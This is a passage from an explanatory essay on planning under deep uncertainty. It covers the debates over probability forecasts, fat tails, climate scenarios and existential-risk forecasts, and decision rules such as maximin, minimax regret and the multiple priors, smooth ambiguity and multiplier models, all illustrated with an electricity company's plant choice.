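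One of Kay and King's main examples is the 2011 meeting at which President Obama decided whether to raid a compound in Pakistan. His advisers' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was inside ranged from about 40 percent to 95 percent. Obama remarked that the odds were about even and that the use of numbers obscured how little anyone knew. Kay and King think he was right to put the estimates aside, admit that he did not know and ask whether the raid made sense anyway. They advise decision makers to begin with the question "What is going on here?", settle on the most believable account, and then look for plans that would still work if that account were wrong. They consider scenarios useful for that last step but oppose assigning probabilities to them.

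This describes Wack's work at Shell well, where understanding the oil exporters' motives mattered more than any percentage, but it is less convincing as a case against numbers in general. Obama would presumably not have sent helicopters into Pakistan on a 2 percent chance, so the rough size of the probability did affect the decision. The tournament results also suggest that percentages for one-off political events carry real information, since rounding them made the forecasts worse. Kay and King's objection is strongest where the list of possible outcomes is itself in doubt, as it was for rooftop power in 1990.

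### Yes-or-no forecasts and extreme losses

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, makes a mathematical objection. Tournament questions usually ask whether something will happen or whether a quantity will pass a threshold. Taleb and two co-authors argued in 2022 that this approach fails for fat-tailed quantities, where a few extreme cases account for much of the total, and called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". Tetlock and two colleagues replied, and Taleb, Richman and two others responded in *The Probability Conflation* (2023).

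The central point of the 2023 reply is an identity. Let X be a loss and K a threshold. The part of the expected loss that comes from losses above K is:

G = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first term is the threshold times the probability of passing it, and a yes-or-no forecast gives that probability. The second term accounts for how far losses go beyond the threshold, and in a fat-tailed distribution it can be much larger than the first.

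Suppose the electricity company's forecasters agree that storm damage next year has a 1 percent chance of exceeding 100 million, and that the chance of it exceeding any larger amount, x million, is 0.01 × (100/x)^α. The number α is called the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. If α is greater than 1, outcomes above 100 million contribute α/(α − 1) million to expected damage. This is the sum of two terms. The first is 100 million times the 1 percent chance of exceeding it, which is 1 million whatever the index. The second is the integral of the chance of exceeding x million, taken from 100 million upward, which is 1/(α − 1) million.

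| Tail index | Chance of a loss above 100 million | Chance of a loss above 1,000 million | Average loss when it exceeds 100 million | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.001% | 150 million | 1.5 million |
| 1.1 | 1% | 0.08% | 1,100 million | 11 million |

A forecaster with a perfect record on the 100 million question could not tell the company which row it was in. Yet a fair insurance premium would be seven times as high in the second row as in the first. Real losses have a ceiling. If the company cannot lose more than 10,000 million, the figure in the second row falls to about 4.7 million, which is still three times the first. If the index is 1 or less and there is no ceiling, the expected loss is infinite. Taleb and colleagues place wars and pandemics in that class.

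Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, had answered that IARPA's programme never set out to measure extreme losses. IARPA wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and it chose events that experts thought had between a 10 and a 90 percent chance. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the advantage of superforecasters with rough figures based on earlier results. To catch half of the events that do happen, ordinary forecasters have to accept false alarms in 31 percent of the cases where the event doesn't happen, and superforecasters in 16 percent. They concede that this advantage probably shrinks towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly.

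They also press Taleb on how to choose which catastrophes to prepare for. Someone can tell a frightening story about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, and preparing for every such story would be ruinously expensive. Rejecting some of them means judging them too improbable to matter. Taleb and colleagues reply that decisions should rest on the shape of the whole distribution and the process behind it, such as whether harms multiply as infections do. This is a better basis than a single percentage, but estimating the shape of a tail from a few extreme events also takes judgement.

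The identity suggests a partial reconciliation. Expected loss depends only on the probabilities of passing thresholds, so forecasts for 1,000 million and 10,000 million as well as 100 million would distinguish the two rows of the table. But no forecaster's track record could show which row is right, because one implies a loss above 1,000 million about once in 100,000 years and the other about once in 1,260. Taleb's objection therefore holds for extreme losses, and planners should not use a good tournament record as evidence about them.

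Taleb and colleagues also ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent would make any practical difference. In the plant example, starting from equal weights, moving two percentage points from high to low demand makes the small units the better choice, but only by about 0.3 million. Moving twenty points makes them better by 18 million. Small refinements change decisions mainly when the plans are nearly tied and the choice hardly matters, whereas large errors are expensive. Planners therefore gain most from getting the probability roughly right, and they could not hope to be more accurate than that over twenty years.

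### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate scientists have argued about whether to assign probabilities to widely used emissions scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It grouped them into four storylines, according to whether the world became more global or more regional and whether it put economic growth or social and environmental goals first. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* described some of the uncertainty, the part that came from factors omitted for lack of knowledge, as "in principle, non-quantifiable and irreducible", and the IPCC refused to call any scenario more likely than another.

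The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001) that people who want to combat global warming first have to assess how likely it is. A sea wall that makes sense if high emissions have a 40 percent chance may be a waste of money if the chance is 2 percent. Schneider also thought that if experts did not supply the probabilities, less knowledgeable users would invent their own.

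Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied that July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes and stop trying to guess the most likely one. According to the summary of the debate in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008), the two held that social systems differ fundamentally from natural ones, and that subjective probabilities in a state of ignorance replace real uncertainty with spurious expert opinion. Schneider answered that scientists also often have to estimate probabilities for natural systems they cannot measure.

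Schneider's prediction about users came true the same year. In 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper wanted to publish probabilities for future warming, and with no guidance from the IPCC they treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely. This was the principle of insufficient reason again, and it had the fault that Keynes identified, because the weight of each storyline depended on how many versions of it the modellers had happened to write.

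Grübler and Nakicenovic made a valid point that Schneider's side did not fully answer, which was that emissions depend on what governments decide, and governments were the main readers of the scenarios. If experts tell ministers that high emissions are unlikely because ministers will act, the ministers may conclude that they need not act. An electricity company that forecasts demand has less of this problem, because it controls its own prices but not most of the other causes of demand.

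Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, added that people tend to find expert probabilities credible when they fit the values and policies those people already favour. They proposed reversing the usual order. Analysts would start from a plan, find the futures in which it does badly, and report how likely those futures would have to be before another plan became the better choice. With the electricity company's rule about low demand, for example, the director can see what she would have to believe to build the large plant, and decide for herself whether she believes it. Lempert and colleagues did not object to probabilities where data can support them, as with the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide.

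The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) recorded both positions on whether scenarios should carry probabilities without choosing between them, and later practice has combined the two. The IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report* (2021) gives no probabilities for its main emissions scenarios but does give them for the climate's response to each. Under one middle scenario, it puts warming by the last two decades of the century at 2.7°C, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. The report also notes that experts consider the highest emissions scenario unlikely given recent developments in energy. The scientists who designed the next set of scenarios left out emissions that high as no longer plausible, which is also a judgement of probability, though it has no percentage attached.

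### Forecasts a century ahead

Forecasters could in principle settle such disagreements by sharing their evidence. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. In 2022 they brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of them specialists in threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. Over four months the participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and earned rewards for arguments that others found persuasive, but neither group changed the other's views much. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

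Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they will not live to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. This could explain why the participants most worried about AI stood out in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that these participants expected much the same as the others over the next few years and something different afterwards.

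In a more intensive attempt, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the sources of their disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Weeks of serious discussion can therefore leave informed people more than a hundredfold apart, although the result does not show how far apart experts usually are, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. The groups' estimates for serious harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 and 30 percent, so much of the dispute was about speed.

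A planner who averaged the two groups' forecasts for 2100 would get about 10 percent, which almost nobody on either side believed. As with the rival climate models, the average would hide the disagreement. Forecasts of electricity demand can draw on far more data than forecasts on these extreme questions, but no one forecasting several decades ahead gets the repeated, quick feedback that made the tournament forecasters good.

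### Between one number and none

Planners can use probabilities without assigning one to each scenario by making conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if something else happens. For example, it is hard to say how fast the world economy will grow this century, but easier if one assumes that globalisation continues quickly. Van Vuuren and colleagues left the four emissions storylines unweighted and estimated probabilities within each one. They ran an energy model 750 times with inputs drawn from ranges that suited the storylines, and found that emissions over the century could total 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon without climate policy. Both the storylines and the inputs contributed to that range. The team acknowledged that the input ranges still rested on expert judgement.

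The electricity company could use conditional forecasts to find out what its forecasters disagree about. Suppose they all accept that low demand has a 60 percent chance if home batteries become cheap and a 20 percent chance if they do not. One forecaster gives cheap batteries a 70 percent chance, which makes the chance of low demand 48 percent. Another gives them a 20 percent chance, which makes it 28 percent. They disagree only about whether batteries will become cheap, so the company can look for evidence on that. But nobody can ever score the forecast for the condition that does not occur.

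Another option is to forecast early indicators, which planners can score within a year or two. Tetlock and colleagues recommend linking such indicators systematically to larger risks, and ask what a prudent president would have done if warnings in late 2019 had raised his estimate of the probability of a pandemic from 1 to 10 percent. For the low-demand scenario, the company might ask whether more than a fifth of new houses in its area will have solar panels by the end of next year. Forecasters have a track record on questions with such short horizons. The answer helps only if the indicator distinguishes between the scenarios, and Rosenberg's participants expected even the best short-term questions they could find to close only a small part of the gap between their own views.

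Planners can also state a probability as a range, known as an imprecise probability. Suppose the company's forecasters agree that medium demand has a one-third chance but can say only that low demand has between a 20 and a 50 percent chance, with high demand taking the rest. The expected payoffs, in millions, are then:

| Plan | Low demand at 20% | Low demand at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A: large plant | 64.7 | 16.7 |
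| B: small units in stages | 49.7 | 31.7 |
| C: no building | 17.7 | 19.2 |

The small units beat building nothing at every probability in the range, so the company can drop plan C without settling the forecasters' dispute. It cannot use the range to choose between the large plant and the small units, because the large plant is better only if the chance of low demand is below 35 percent.

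## Rules for choosing a plan when probabilities are unknown

The electricity company needs a rule for choosing between the large plant and the small units when the chance of low demand could be anywhere between 20 and 50 percent. Some rules use only the payoffs, while others start from a set of probabilities and give more weight to the unfavourable ones.

Decision theorists agree that the first step is to discard dominated plans, which requires no probabilities. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls a plan dominated if some other plan does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. This step eliminates nothing in the plant example, because the options are the large plant (A), the small units (B) and building nothing (C), and none of them dominates another.

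### Rules that use only the payoffs

Equal weights narrowly favoured the large plant. Three other classic rules do without probabilities altogether.

The first is maximin, which picks the plan whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are −40 million for A, 10 million for B and 15 million for C, so the company builds nothing. Maximin gives the best available guarantee, but it ignores almost all other information. The company would still build nothing, to gain 5 million in the worst case, if the small units earned 7,000 million under high demand instead of 70 million, or if every forecaster put the chance of low demand at one in a thousand. The rule makes sense against an opponent who picks the outcome after seeing the plan, or where a bad result would be ruinous. Neither condition applies here, because no opponent sets electricity demand and a payoff of 10 million would not ruin the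 company.

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed a compromise in 1951. The chooser sets a pessimism weight a between 0 and 1 and values each plan by blending its worst and best payoffs:

value = a × worst payoff + (1 − a) × best payoff

In the plant example this gives, in millions:

- plan A: 120 − 160a;
- plan B: 70 − 60a;
- plan C: 20 − 5a.

Under Hurwicz's rule, where a is the weight given to the worst case, the company builds the large plant if a is below 0.5, the small units if a is between 0.5 and about 0.91, and nothing if a is above that. When a is 1, the rule is the same as maximin. Hurwicz's rule considers the best case as well as the worst, but ignores the outcomes in between. The large plant would have the same value under the rule if it lost 39 million under medium demand instead of earning 50 million.

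Minimax regret compares each plan with what the company could have earned had it known the scenario in advance. The best available payoffs are 120 million under high demand, 50 million under medium demand and 20 million under low demand. Subtracting each plan's payoff from these gives its regret:

| Plan | High demand | Medium demand | Low demand | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large plant | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
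| B: small units in stages | 50 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| C: no building | 105 | 30 | 0 | 105 |

The rule picks plan B because it has the smallest figure in the last column. The small units are not the best plan in any scenario, but they are never more than 50 million short of the best. Building nothing, which maximin selected, does worst by this measure because the company could miss out on 105 million.

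Manski explains the difference between maximin and minimax regret with a choice of medical treatment. Suppose the evidence shows that between 50 and 60 percent of patients survive with the old treatment, and between 30 and 90 percent with a new one. Maximin selects the old treatment because its worst possible survival rate is 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for the new one. If the true rates are 50 and 90 percent, however, survival is 40 percentage points lower with the old treatment than with the new one. If they are 60 and 30 percent, it is 30 points lower with the new treatment. Minimax regret selects the new treatment because its largest possible shortfall is smaller.

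Under minimax regret, a health service that can use both the old and new treatments should split its patients between them. In this example, 57 percent would get the new treatment, which reduces the largest possible regret from 30 points to about 17. Under maximin, everyone would still get the old one. Manski compares splitting to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. The electricity company could also split its investment if it could buy shares in projects. Forty percent of a large plant and 60 percent of the small units would earn 90, 47 or −10 million, depending on the scenario, with a largest regret of 30 million. Splitting is more often possible in medicine because it is easier to divide a group of patients than a power station.

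Regret can also guide choices based on trial results. Conventional tests hold the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment to 5 percent and usually accept a 10 to 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a better one, regardless of how many deaths each mistake would cause. The regret of a decision procedure in a given state of the world is the chance that it leads to the wrong choice, multiplied by the loss from that choice. A 20 percent chance of a mistake that causes ten additional deaths per thousand patients has a regret of two deaths per thousand. Manski argues that regret is a better basis for choosing treatments than fixed error rates.

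### When an unchosen plan changes the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose we add plan D, an even larger plant that would earn 135 million under high demand and 40 million under medium demand, but lose 80 million under low demand. The best payoff under high demand rises from 120 million to 135 million, which raises the regrets of the other three plans in that scenario.

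| Plan | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
|---|---|---|
| A: large plant | 60 | 60 |
| B: small units in stages | 50 | 65 |
| C: no building | 105 | 120 |
| D: even larger plant | – | 100 |

The company would have built the small units, but after hearing about plan D, it builds the large plant instead, even though it rejects plan D. Nothing about demand or plans A and B has changed. Expected utility and maximin never produce a reversal like this, because they value each plan without reference to the others.

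Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends choices that depend on context. He argues that a rational response to ambiguity aims at robustness, and that robust choices can legitimately violate the usual consistency requirements. This defence is plausible when a new option reveals how much the company could have gained. It is less persuasive when nobody would adopt the new option, because an engineer who favoured the large plant could get that plant approved by proposing a bigger one. A company that uses minimax regret should at least agree on the list of serious plans before anyone calculates regrets.

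### The multiple priors model

The rules so far make no use of what the forecasters do agree on. Gilboa and Schmeidler's multiple priors model does. The company starts with its belief set P, the distributions it cannot confidently rule out, and values each plan at its lowest expected utility in that set:

V(plan) = minimum over p in P of [p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)]

The company then chooses the plan with the highest V. With the forecasters' range for low demand, V is 16.7 million for A, 31.7 million for B and 17.7 million for C, so the company chooses B and builds the small units.

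To see how the width of the belief set matters, keep medium demand at one third and let the probability of low demand be anything from ⅓ − d to ⅓ + d, with high demand taking the rest. Moving one percentage point of probability from high to low demand costs plan A 1.6 million and plan B 0.6 million, and adds 0.05 million to plan C. The worst-case values in millions are therefore:

- plan A: 43.3 − 160d;
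- plan B: 41.7 − 60d;
- plan C: 18.3 − 5d.

| d | Range for low demand | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 43.3 | 41.7 | 18.3 |
| 0.01 | 32–34% | 41.7 | 41.1 | 18.3 |
| 0.1 | 23–43% | 27.3 | 35.7 | 17.8 |
| 0.2 | 13–53% | 11.3 | 29.7 | 17.3 |
| ⅓ | 0–67% | −10.0 | 21.7 | 16.7 |

The small units rank above the large plant once d exceeds about 0.017, where the probability of low demand ranges from about 32 to 35 percent. The ranking changes at such a small d because the two plans were nearly tied to begin with. Building nothing (plan C) never ranks first, even at the largest possible d, because the small units have a higher expected payoff under every belief in the set.

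In this example, the multiple priors model leads to a different choice from maximin, the rule of planning for the worst scenario, although people often describe the model that way too. Under maximin, the company builds nothing. Ilut and Schneider point out that the multiple priors model reproduces maximin only with an extreme belief set, one that includes the certainty of each scenario. The theory doesn't require such a set, and economists often use a fairly small one in applied work.

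The worst-case belief also differs between plans. For the large plant and the small units, it is the one that gives low demand its highest probability. For plan C, it is the one that gives high demand its highest probability, because building nothing earns least when demand is high. A company using the model checks each plan against the belief least favourable to it, rather than expecting low demand in general.

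Ellsberg proposed a rule of this kind in 1961. The chooser forms a best estimate of the probabilities and a degree of confidence ρ in it, then scores each plan as ρ times its expected utility under that estimate plus (1 − ρ) times its lowest expected utility under the distributions that still seem reasonable. Machina and Siniscalchi show that this is a special case of the multiple priors model. If the company's estimate gives equal weights and it rules out no distribution, it builds the large plant only if ρ is above about 0.97 and builds nothing only if ρ is below about 0.18. In this case the rule ranges from expected utility (ρ = 1) to maximin (ρ = 0).

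The economist Truman Bewley used a belief set differently. In his model, one plan is better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under every belief in the set. If no alternative is better than the current plan by this test, the chooser keeps it. With d at 0.1, both building plans beat plan C under every belief, but neither building plan beats the other under every belief. A company already committed to the large plant or the small units would therefore carry on with its plan. Under Bewley's rule, a company doesn't have to act as if an unfavourable belief were right, but the rule doesn't settle the choice between A and B for a company that has committed to neither.

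### The axioms and hedging

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their model from conditions on choice, as Savage had done for expected utility. They had to weaken the condition called independence, which requires that someone who prefers one plan to another still prefers it after mixing both, in the same proportions, with any third plan. The typical choices in Ellsberg's bets violate this condition, and a sensible person might violate it because mixing plans can hedge against unknown probabilities.

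Suppose the electricity company could also invest in home batteries, whose payoffs are the reverse of the large plant's. The batteries would lose 40 million under high demand, earn 50 million under medium demand and earn 120 million under low demand. With d at 0.1, each investment has a worst-case value of 27.3 million, so the company is indifferent between them. A half share in each would earn 40 million under high demand, 50 million under medium demand and 40 million under low demand. Because the half shares earn the same under high and low demand, it doesn't matter which is more likely, and the combination is worth 43.3 million under every belief in the set.

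Independence would require the company to be indifferent between the half shares and either investment alone. If the batteries are as good as the plant, mixing each with more batteries should leave them equally good. But the company has a reason to prefer the mixture, because it removes the dependence on unknown odds. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore replaced independence with two weaker axioms:

- *Uncertainty aversion.* If a person is indifferent between two plans, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
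- *Certainty independence.* Mixing two plans in the same proportions with the same sure payoff does not change which one a person prefers.

The second axiom is based on the idea that a sure payoff cannot hedge anything. If the company sold half of whatever it built for a fixed 10 million, the plan that was better before the sale would still be better after it.

Strictly, the axioms concern mixtures of chances, where a half-and-half mixture gives the chooser an even chance of each plan's payoff in every scenario. For a company that values money in proportion to its amount, a half share in each plan has the same effect. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies the two axioms and some standard conditions exactly when they choose as if they had a belief set and valued each plan at its lowest expected utility across that set. The standard conditions include ranking all plans consistently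 and never preferring a plan that is worse in every scenario.

### The smooth ambiguity model

Under the multiple priors model only the least favourable belief affects a plan's value, even if the company considers that belief much less plausible than the rest. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed an alternative in 2005 that uses all of them. The chooser gives each model of the world a weight m, finds the plan's expected utility under each model, and passes the results through a second function φ before averaging:

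V(plan) = m₁φ(EU₁) + m₂φ(EU₂) + … + mₖφ(EUₖ)

If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, the chooser dislikes plans whose expected utility varies from model to model. This resembles risk aversion, but it applies to doubt about which model is right.

Suppose d is 0.1 and the company gives equal weight to the two ends of the range, a model with a 43.3 percent chance of low demand and one with a 23.3 percent chance. Let φ be the natural logarithm. The large plant has an expected payoff of 27.3 million under the first model and 59.3 million under the second. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives √(27.3 × 59.3), or 40.3 million. The small units have expected payoffs of 35.7 and 47.7 million, which combine to 41.2 million. The company still builds the small units, but their advantage is less than 1 million, compared with more than 8 million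 under the multiple priors model.

It also takes more disagreement to change the decision. With a logarithmic φ, the small units rank above the large plant when d reaches about 0.08, compared with 0.017 before. The penalty in the smooth model grows roughly with the square of d when d is small, so slight disagreement has very little effect.

The smooth model is attractive mainly because it appears to separate information (the models and their weights) from attitude (the shape of φ). Machina and Siniscalchi question how far this works in practice. Observing the weights and the shape of φ directly would require seeing people bet on which model is true. An experimenter can settle such a bet about an urn by opening it, but settling one about two models of electricity demand is much harder, since twenty years of data might fit both. Choices among ordinary plans are not generally enough to work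 out the weights and the shape of φ separately.

### The multiplier model

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two macroeconomists, developed a model for people who have one model of the world but do not fully trust it. The chooser starts with a reference distribution q and considers every other distribution p, adding a penalty that grows with p's distance from q:

V(plan) = minimum over p of [EU under p + θR(p, q)], where R(p, q) = p₁ln(p₁/q₁) + … + pₙln(pₙ/qₙ)

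R is the relative entropy, which is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q. θ measures trust in the reference distribution. If θ is very large, even small departures from that distribution carry a large penalty, so the minimizing p stays close to it and the model is close to expected utility. If θ is near zero, departures carry almost no penalty and the model approaches maximin.

Machina and Siniscalchi describe an opponent who picks the probabilities to hurt the decision maker but incurs a penalty for the choice. In the multiple priors model, the penalty is zero for distributions inside the belief set and infinite for all others, while the multiplier model has no such boundary.

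The minimum has an exact solution, which makes the model easy to use:

V(plan) = −θ ln[q₁exp(−u(x₁)/θ) + … + qₙexp(−u(xₙ)/θ)]

With equal reference probabilities and θ at 100 million, the large plant is worth 22.3 million, the small units 38.6 million and building nothing 18.3 million. The minimizing distribution for the large plant has a 62 percent chance of low demand, compared with 44 percent for the small units, which lose less from low demand. The company builds the large plant if θ is above about 1,100 million and builds nothing if θ is below about 7 million. Plan C can be the best choice here because the probability of medium demand can also change in this model.

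Under the multiplier model, the choice of plan can depend on the size of the stakes. If every payoff in the example were a twentieth as large, so that the large plant earned 6 million, earned 2.5 million or lost 2 million, a company with θ at 100 million would build the large plant. Under the multiple priors model, dividing all the payoffs by twenty would leave the ranking unchanged, because that model satisfies certainty independence, which the multiplier model violates. It seems reasonable to worry less about the odds when little is at stake, so this sensitivity to stakes counts in the multiplier model's favour.

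The exact solution also shows that when all the plans' payoffs depend on uncertain demand, the multiplier model ranks the plans exactly as an expected utility maximiser would with the single belief q and the utility function −exp(−u/θ). This is a weakness, because an observer cannot tell from the choice among A, B and C whether the company distrusts its probabilities or is just more averse to risk. The two models differ only when bets with known odds are also available, because the multiplier model then implies more caution towards uncertain demand than towards a fair coin.

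### Whether one prior is enough

Followers of Savage, usually called Bayesians, reply that these rules are unnecessary. A company that chooses the small units when d is 0.1 acts as if it believed low demand had a 43.3 percent chance, so it might as well adopt that belief and maximise expected utility.

A single belief can explain any one of these choices, but not all of them, if the company values money in proportion to its amount. Suppose it must also choose between the home battery business and a smaller version of it, which reverses the small units' payoffs and so earns 10 million under high demand, 45 million under medium demand and 70 million under low demand. With d at 0.1, the multiple priors model ranks the smaller version higher, by the same margin as before. An expected utility maximiser who prefers the small units to the large plant must believe that low demand is more likely than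 high demand by at least 3.3 percentage points, while one who prefers the smaller battery business must believe that high demand is more likely by at least that much.

A Bayesian can correctly answer that the company may be averse to risk. With equal probabilities and enough risk aversion, it would choose the safer version in both cases, so cautious planning alone is not evidence of ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg's two-prize bets rule out risk aversion as an explanation. The Bayesian position is therefore hard to refute with ordinary business decisions, and the case against it depends on whether the choices people make in Ellsberg's bets are reasonable.

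Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that Ellsberg's choices are not rational. Accepting them as rational, they say, also means accepting behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as letting sunk costs affect a decision or preferring not to receive information. These problems arise when a person makes a series of decisions over time. They suggest that people who make Ellsberg's choices are following a habit that serves them well in everyday life, where someone else may be able to manipulate the odds, and misapplying it in experiments where nobody can.

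A special issue of Economics and Philosophy (2009) published their critique alongside articles by Gilboa, Schmeidler, Mukerji and others. Defenders of ambiguity models answer the charge of irrationality by asking where the single prior is supposed to come from. The electricity company knows too much about demand to treat the scenarios as symmetrical, like the sides of a coin, but too little to arrive at one distribution. Admitting this may be more rational than inventing a number. Habit may well explain what people do with urns, but that explanation doesn't help a planner choose a number. The Bayesian can say that any honest guess will do, but plans A and B are nearly tied, so that guess would decide what the company builds.

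### Separating information from attitude

Another objection is that a wide belief set might mean either that the company has little evidence or that it has good evidence and is very cautious. A generalisation of the multiple priors model illustrates the problem. It applies Hurwicz's idea to the belief set, giving weight a to the lowest expected utility and 1 − a to the highest. In the plant example, a company with d at 0.3 and a weight of ⅔ on the lowest value assigns the same values as a company with d at 0.1 that considers only the lowest. The two companies would therefore make the same choices among these plans, even though the first has wider doubts and the second is as pessimistic as the model allows. Machina and Siniscalchi report a similar result for Ellsberg's three-colour urn.

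Separating a lack of evidence from aversion to ambiguity matters in practice because more research can reduce only the first. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, October 2026) proposes a way to specify the two separately and then combine them into a belief set. The chooser first states how plausible each model is, as a Bayesian would, and then sets a number β between 0 and 1 for aversion to ambiguity. In one version, the belief set contains every average of the models that the chooser can reach by increasing the weight on any group of them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − β). The chooser then values each plan under its worst-case belief, as in the multiple priors model.

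Suppose a person considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible for an event. If β is 0, the belief set contains only the average, which is one half. If β is 0.6, the set runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Evidence then narrows the set without any change in the person's attitude. It runs from about 0.31 to 0.69 after four observations in which the event occurred twice, and from about 0.36 to 0.64 after ten evenly split observations.

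Suppose the electricity company considers every chance of low demand within 30 percentage points of one third equally plausible. The method then gives d = 0.3β, so d is 0.1 when β is ⅓. A bolder company with the same evidence and a β of 0.05 would have a d of 0.015 and would build the large plant. The directors of the two companies could see that they agree on the forecasts but differ in how cautious they are.

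The smooth model also separates information from attitude in principle, but Van Oosten and Wang show that it works properly only for people who judge known risks by expected utility. Banks, for example, must instead set aside capital according to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Suppose a bank could lose 100 million and looks at the worst 5 percent of cases. If one model gives the loss a 10 percent chance and another gives it no chance, the expected shortfalls are 100 million and zero, which average 50 million. But if the bank averages the models first, the loss has a 5 percent chance and the expected shortfall is 100 million. A bank that averaged results across models could therefore reduce its required capital by claiming to be less sure which model is right. Taking the worst case over a belief set avoids this.

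A drawback of their method is that the chooser must say how plausible every model is. Manski uses "ambiguity" only for cases where a decision maker does not find it credible to put a probability distribution on the unknowns. In those cases, the method only moves the difficulty from the probabilities of the scenarios to the plausibility of the models. The method is more useful when people accept roughly the same evidence but differ in how cautious they want to be.

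All the models might also be wrong, a concern that Van Oosten and Wang address with a separate parameter. Around each distribution in the belief set, the chooser also considers others within a fixed relative entropy, the measure of distance that the multiplier model uses. This guards against models that are slightly wrong about the odds of high, medium or low demand, but not against outcomes that nobody has listed. Manski says decision theory as a whole has the same limitation, because it assumes that the chooser can list every possible state of the world.

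Manski does not think theory can pick out one correct rule. When no plan dominates the others, he writes, nobody can show that a particular plan is optimal, only that it is reasonable by some stated criterion. He considers a claim of optimality fragile if it depends on accepting one forecast and rejecting the rest. He thinks society should decide what counts as a good outcome, and researchers should decide which possibilities the evidence leaves open. The electricity company's directors therefore have to choose the rule and its pessimism weight, β or θ, and should not present that choice as one of the forecasters' findings.

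## How ambiguity changes the value of a plan

The electricity company has so far chosen among whole plans. Planners also have to decide how much to stake, such as how large a pilot to run or how much of a budget to commit to an unfamiliar market. The economists Cosmin Ilut and Martin Schneider show that risk and ambiguity affect this decision differently. They use the multiple priors model, in which planners value each plan under its worst-case belief.

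### Losses from small stakes

Suppose a person starts with a certain level of consumption c and adds a bet that pays s times an uncertain return z. Ilut and Schneider (2012), in *Ambiguous Business Cycles*, expand the utility of the result around the point where s is zero. For a single period, the expansion is:

E[u(c + sz)] ≈ u(c) + s·u′(c)·E[z] + ½s²·u″(c)·E[z²]

E is the expected value. Marginal utility, u′, is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption, and u″ is the rate at which marginal utility changes as consumption rises. For a risk-averse person, u″ is negative.

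Under risk, the person knows the odds. If the bet is fair, E[z] is zero and the middle term disappears. The loss comes from the last term, which grows with the square of the stake, so economists call it a second-order loss.

Under ambiguity about the mean, the person knows only that E[z] lies between −m and m. Someone who bets on z fears that the mean is −m, so the middle term becomes a loss of s·m·u′(c). Someone who bets against z (negative s) fears that the mean is +m and faces a loss of the same size. This first-order loss grows in proportion to the stake, and it remains even if the person is indifferent to risk (u″ = 0).

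To put numbers on this, set c to 1, so that stakes and losses are shares of wealth, and divide by u′(c). Let relative risk aversion, −c·u″/u′, be 2 and the standard deviation of z be 0.2. The loss from risk is then ½ × 2 × 0.2² × s², or 0.04s². If the mean is known only to lie within 0.02 of zero, the loss from ambiguity is 0.02s. For someone with $1 million:

| Stake | Loss from risk | Loss from ambiguity |
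|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4 | $200 |
| $100,000 | $400 | $2,000 |
| $500,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

The losses from risk and ambiguity are equal when the person stakes half their wealth, and the loss from ambiguity is larger at every smaller stake. On the $10,000 bet, an expected return of 0.04 percent compensates for risk. Compensating for ambiguity takes another 2 percentage points, however small the bet.

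The result depends on doubt about the average return. If forecasters agree on that average and disagree only about how much returns vary, the middle term is zero under every belief and the loss is second-order again.

### Precautionary saving

People who are unsure of their future income often save more, which economists call precautionary saving. A person saves up to the point where one more unit of consumption is worth as much today as they expect it to be worth later. Uncertainty therefore raises saving if it raises expected marginal utility in the future. If future consumption is c + αz, where α is the scale of the uncertainty, that expectation is approximately:

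E[u′(c + αz)] ≈ u′(c) + α·u″(c)·E[z] + ½α²·u‴(c)·E[z²]
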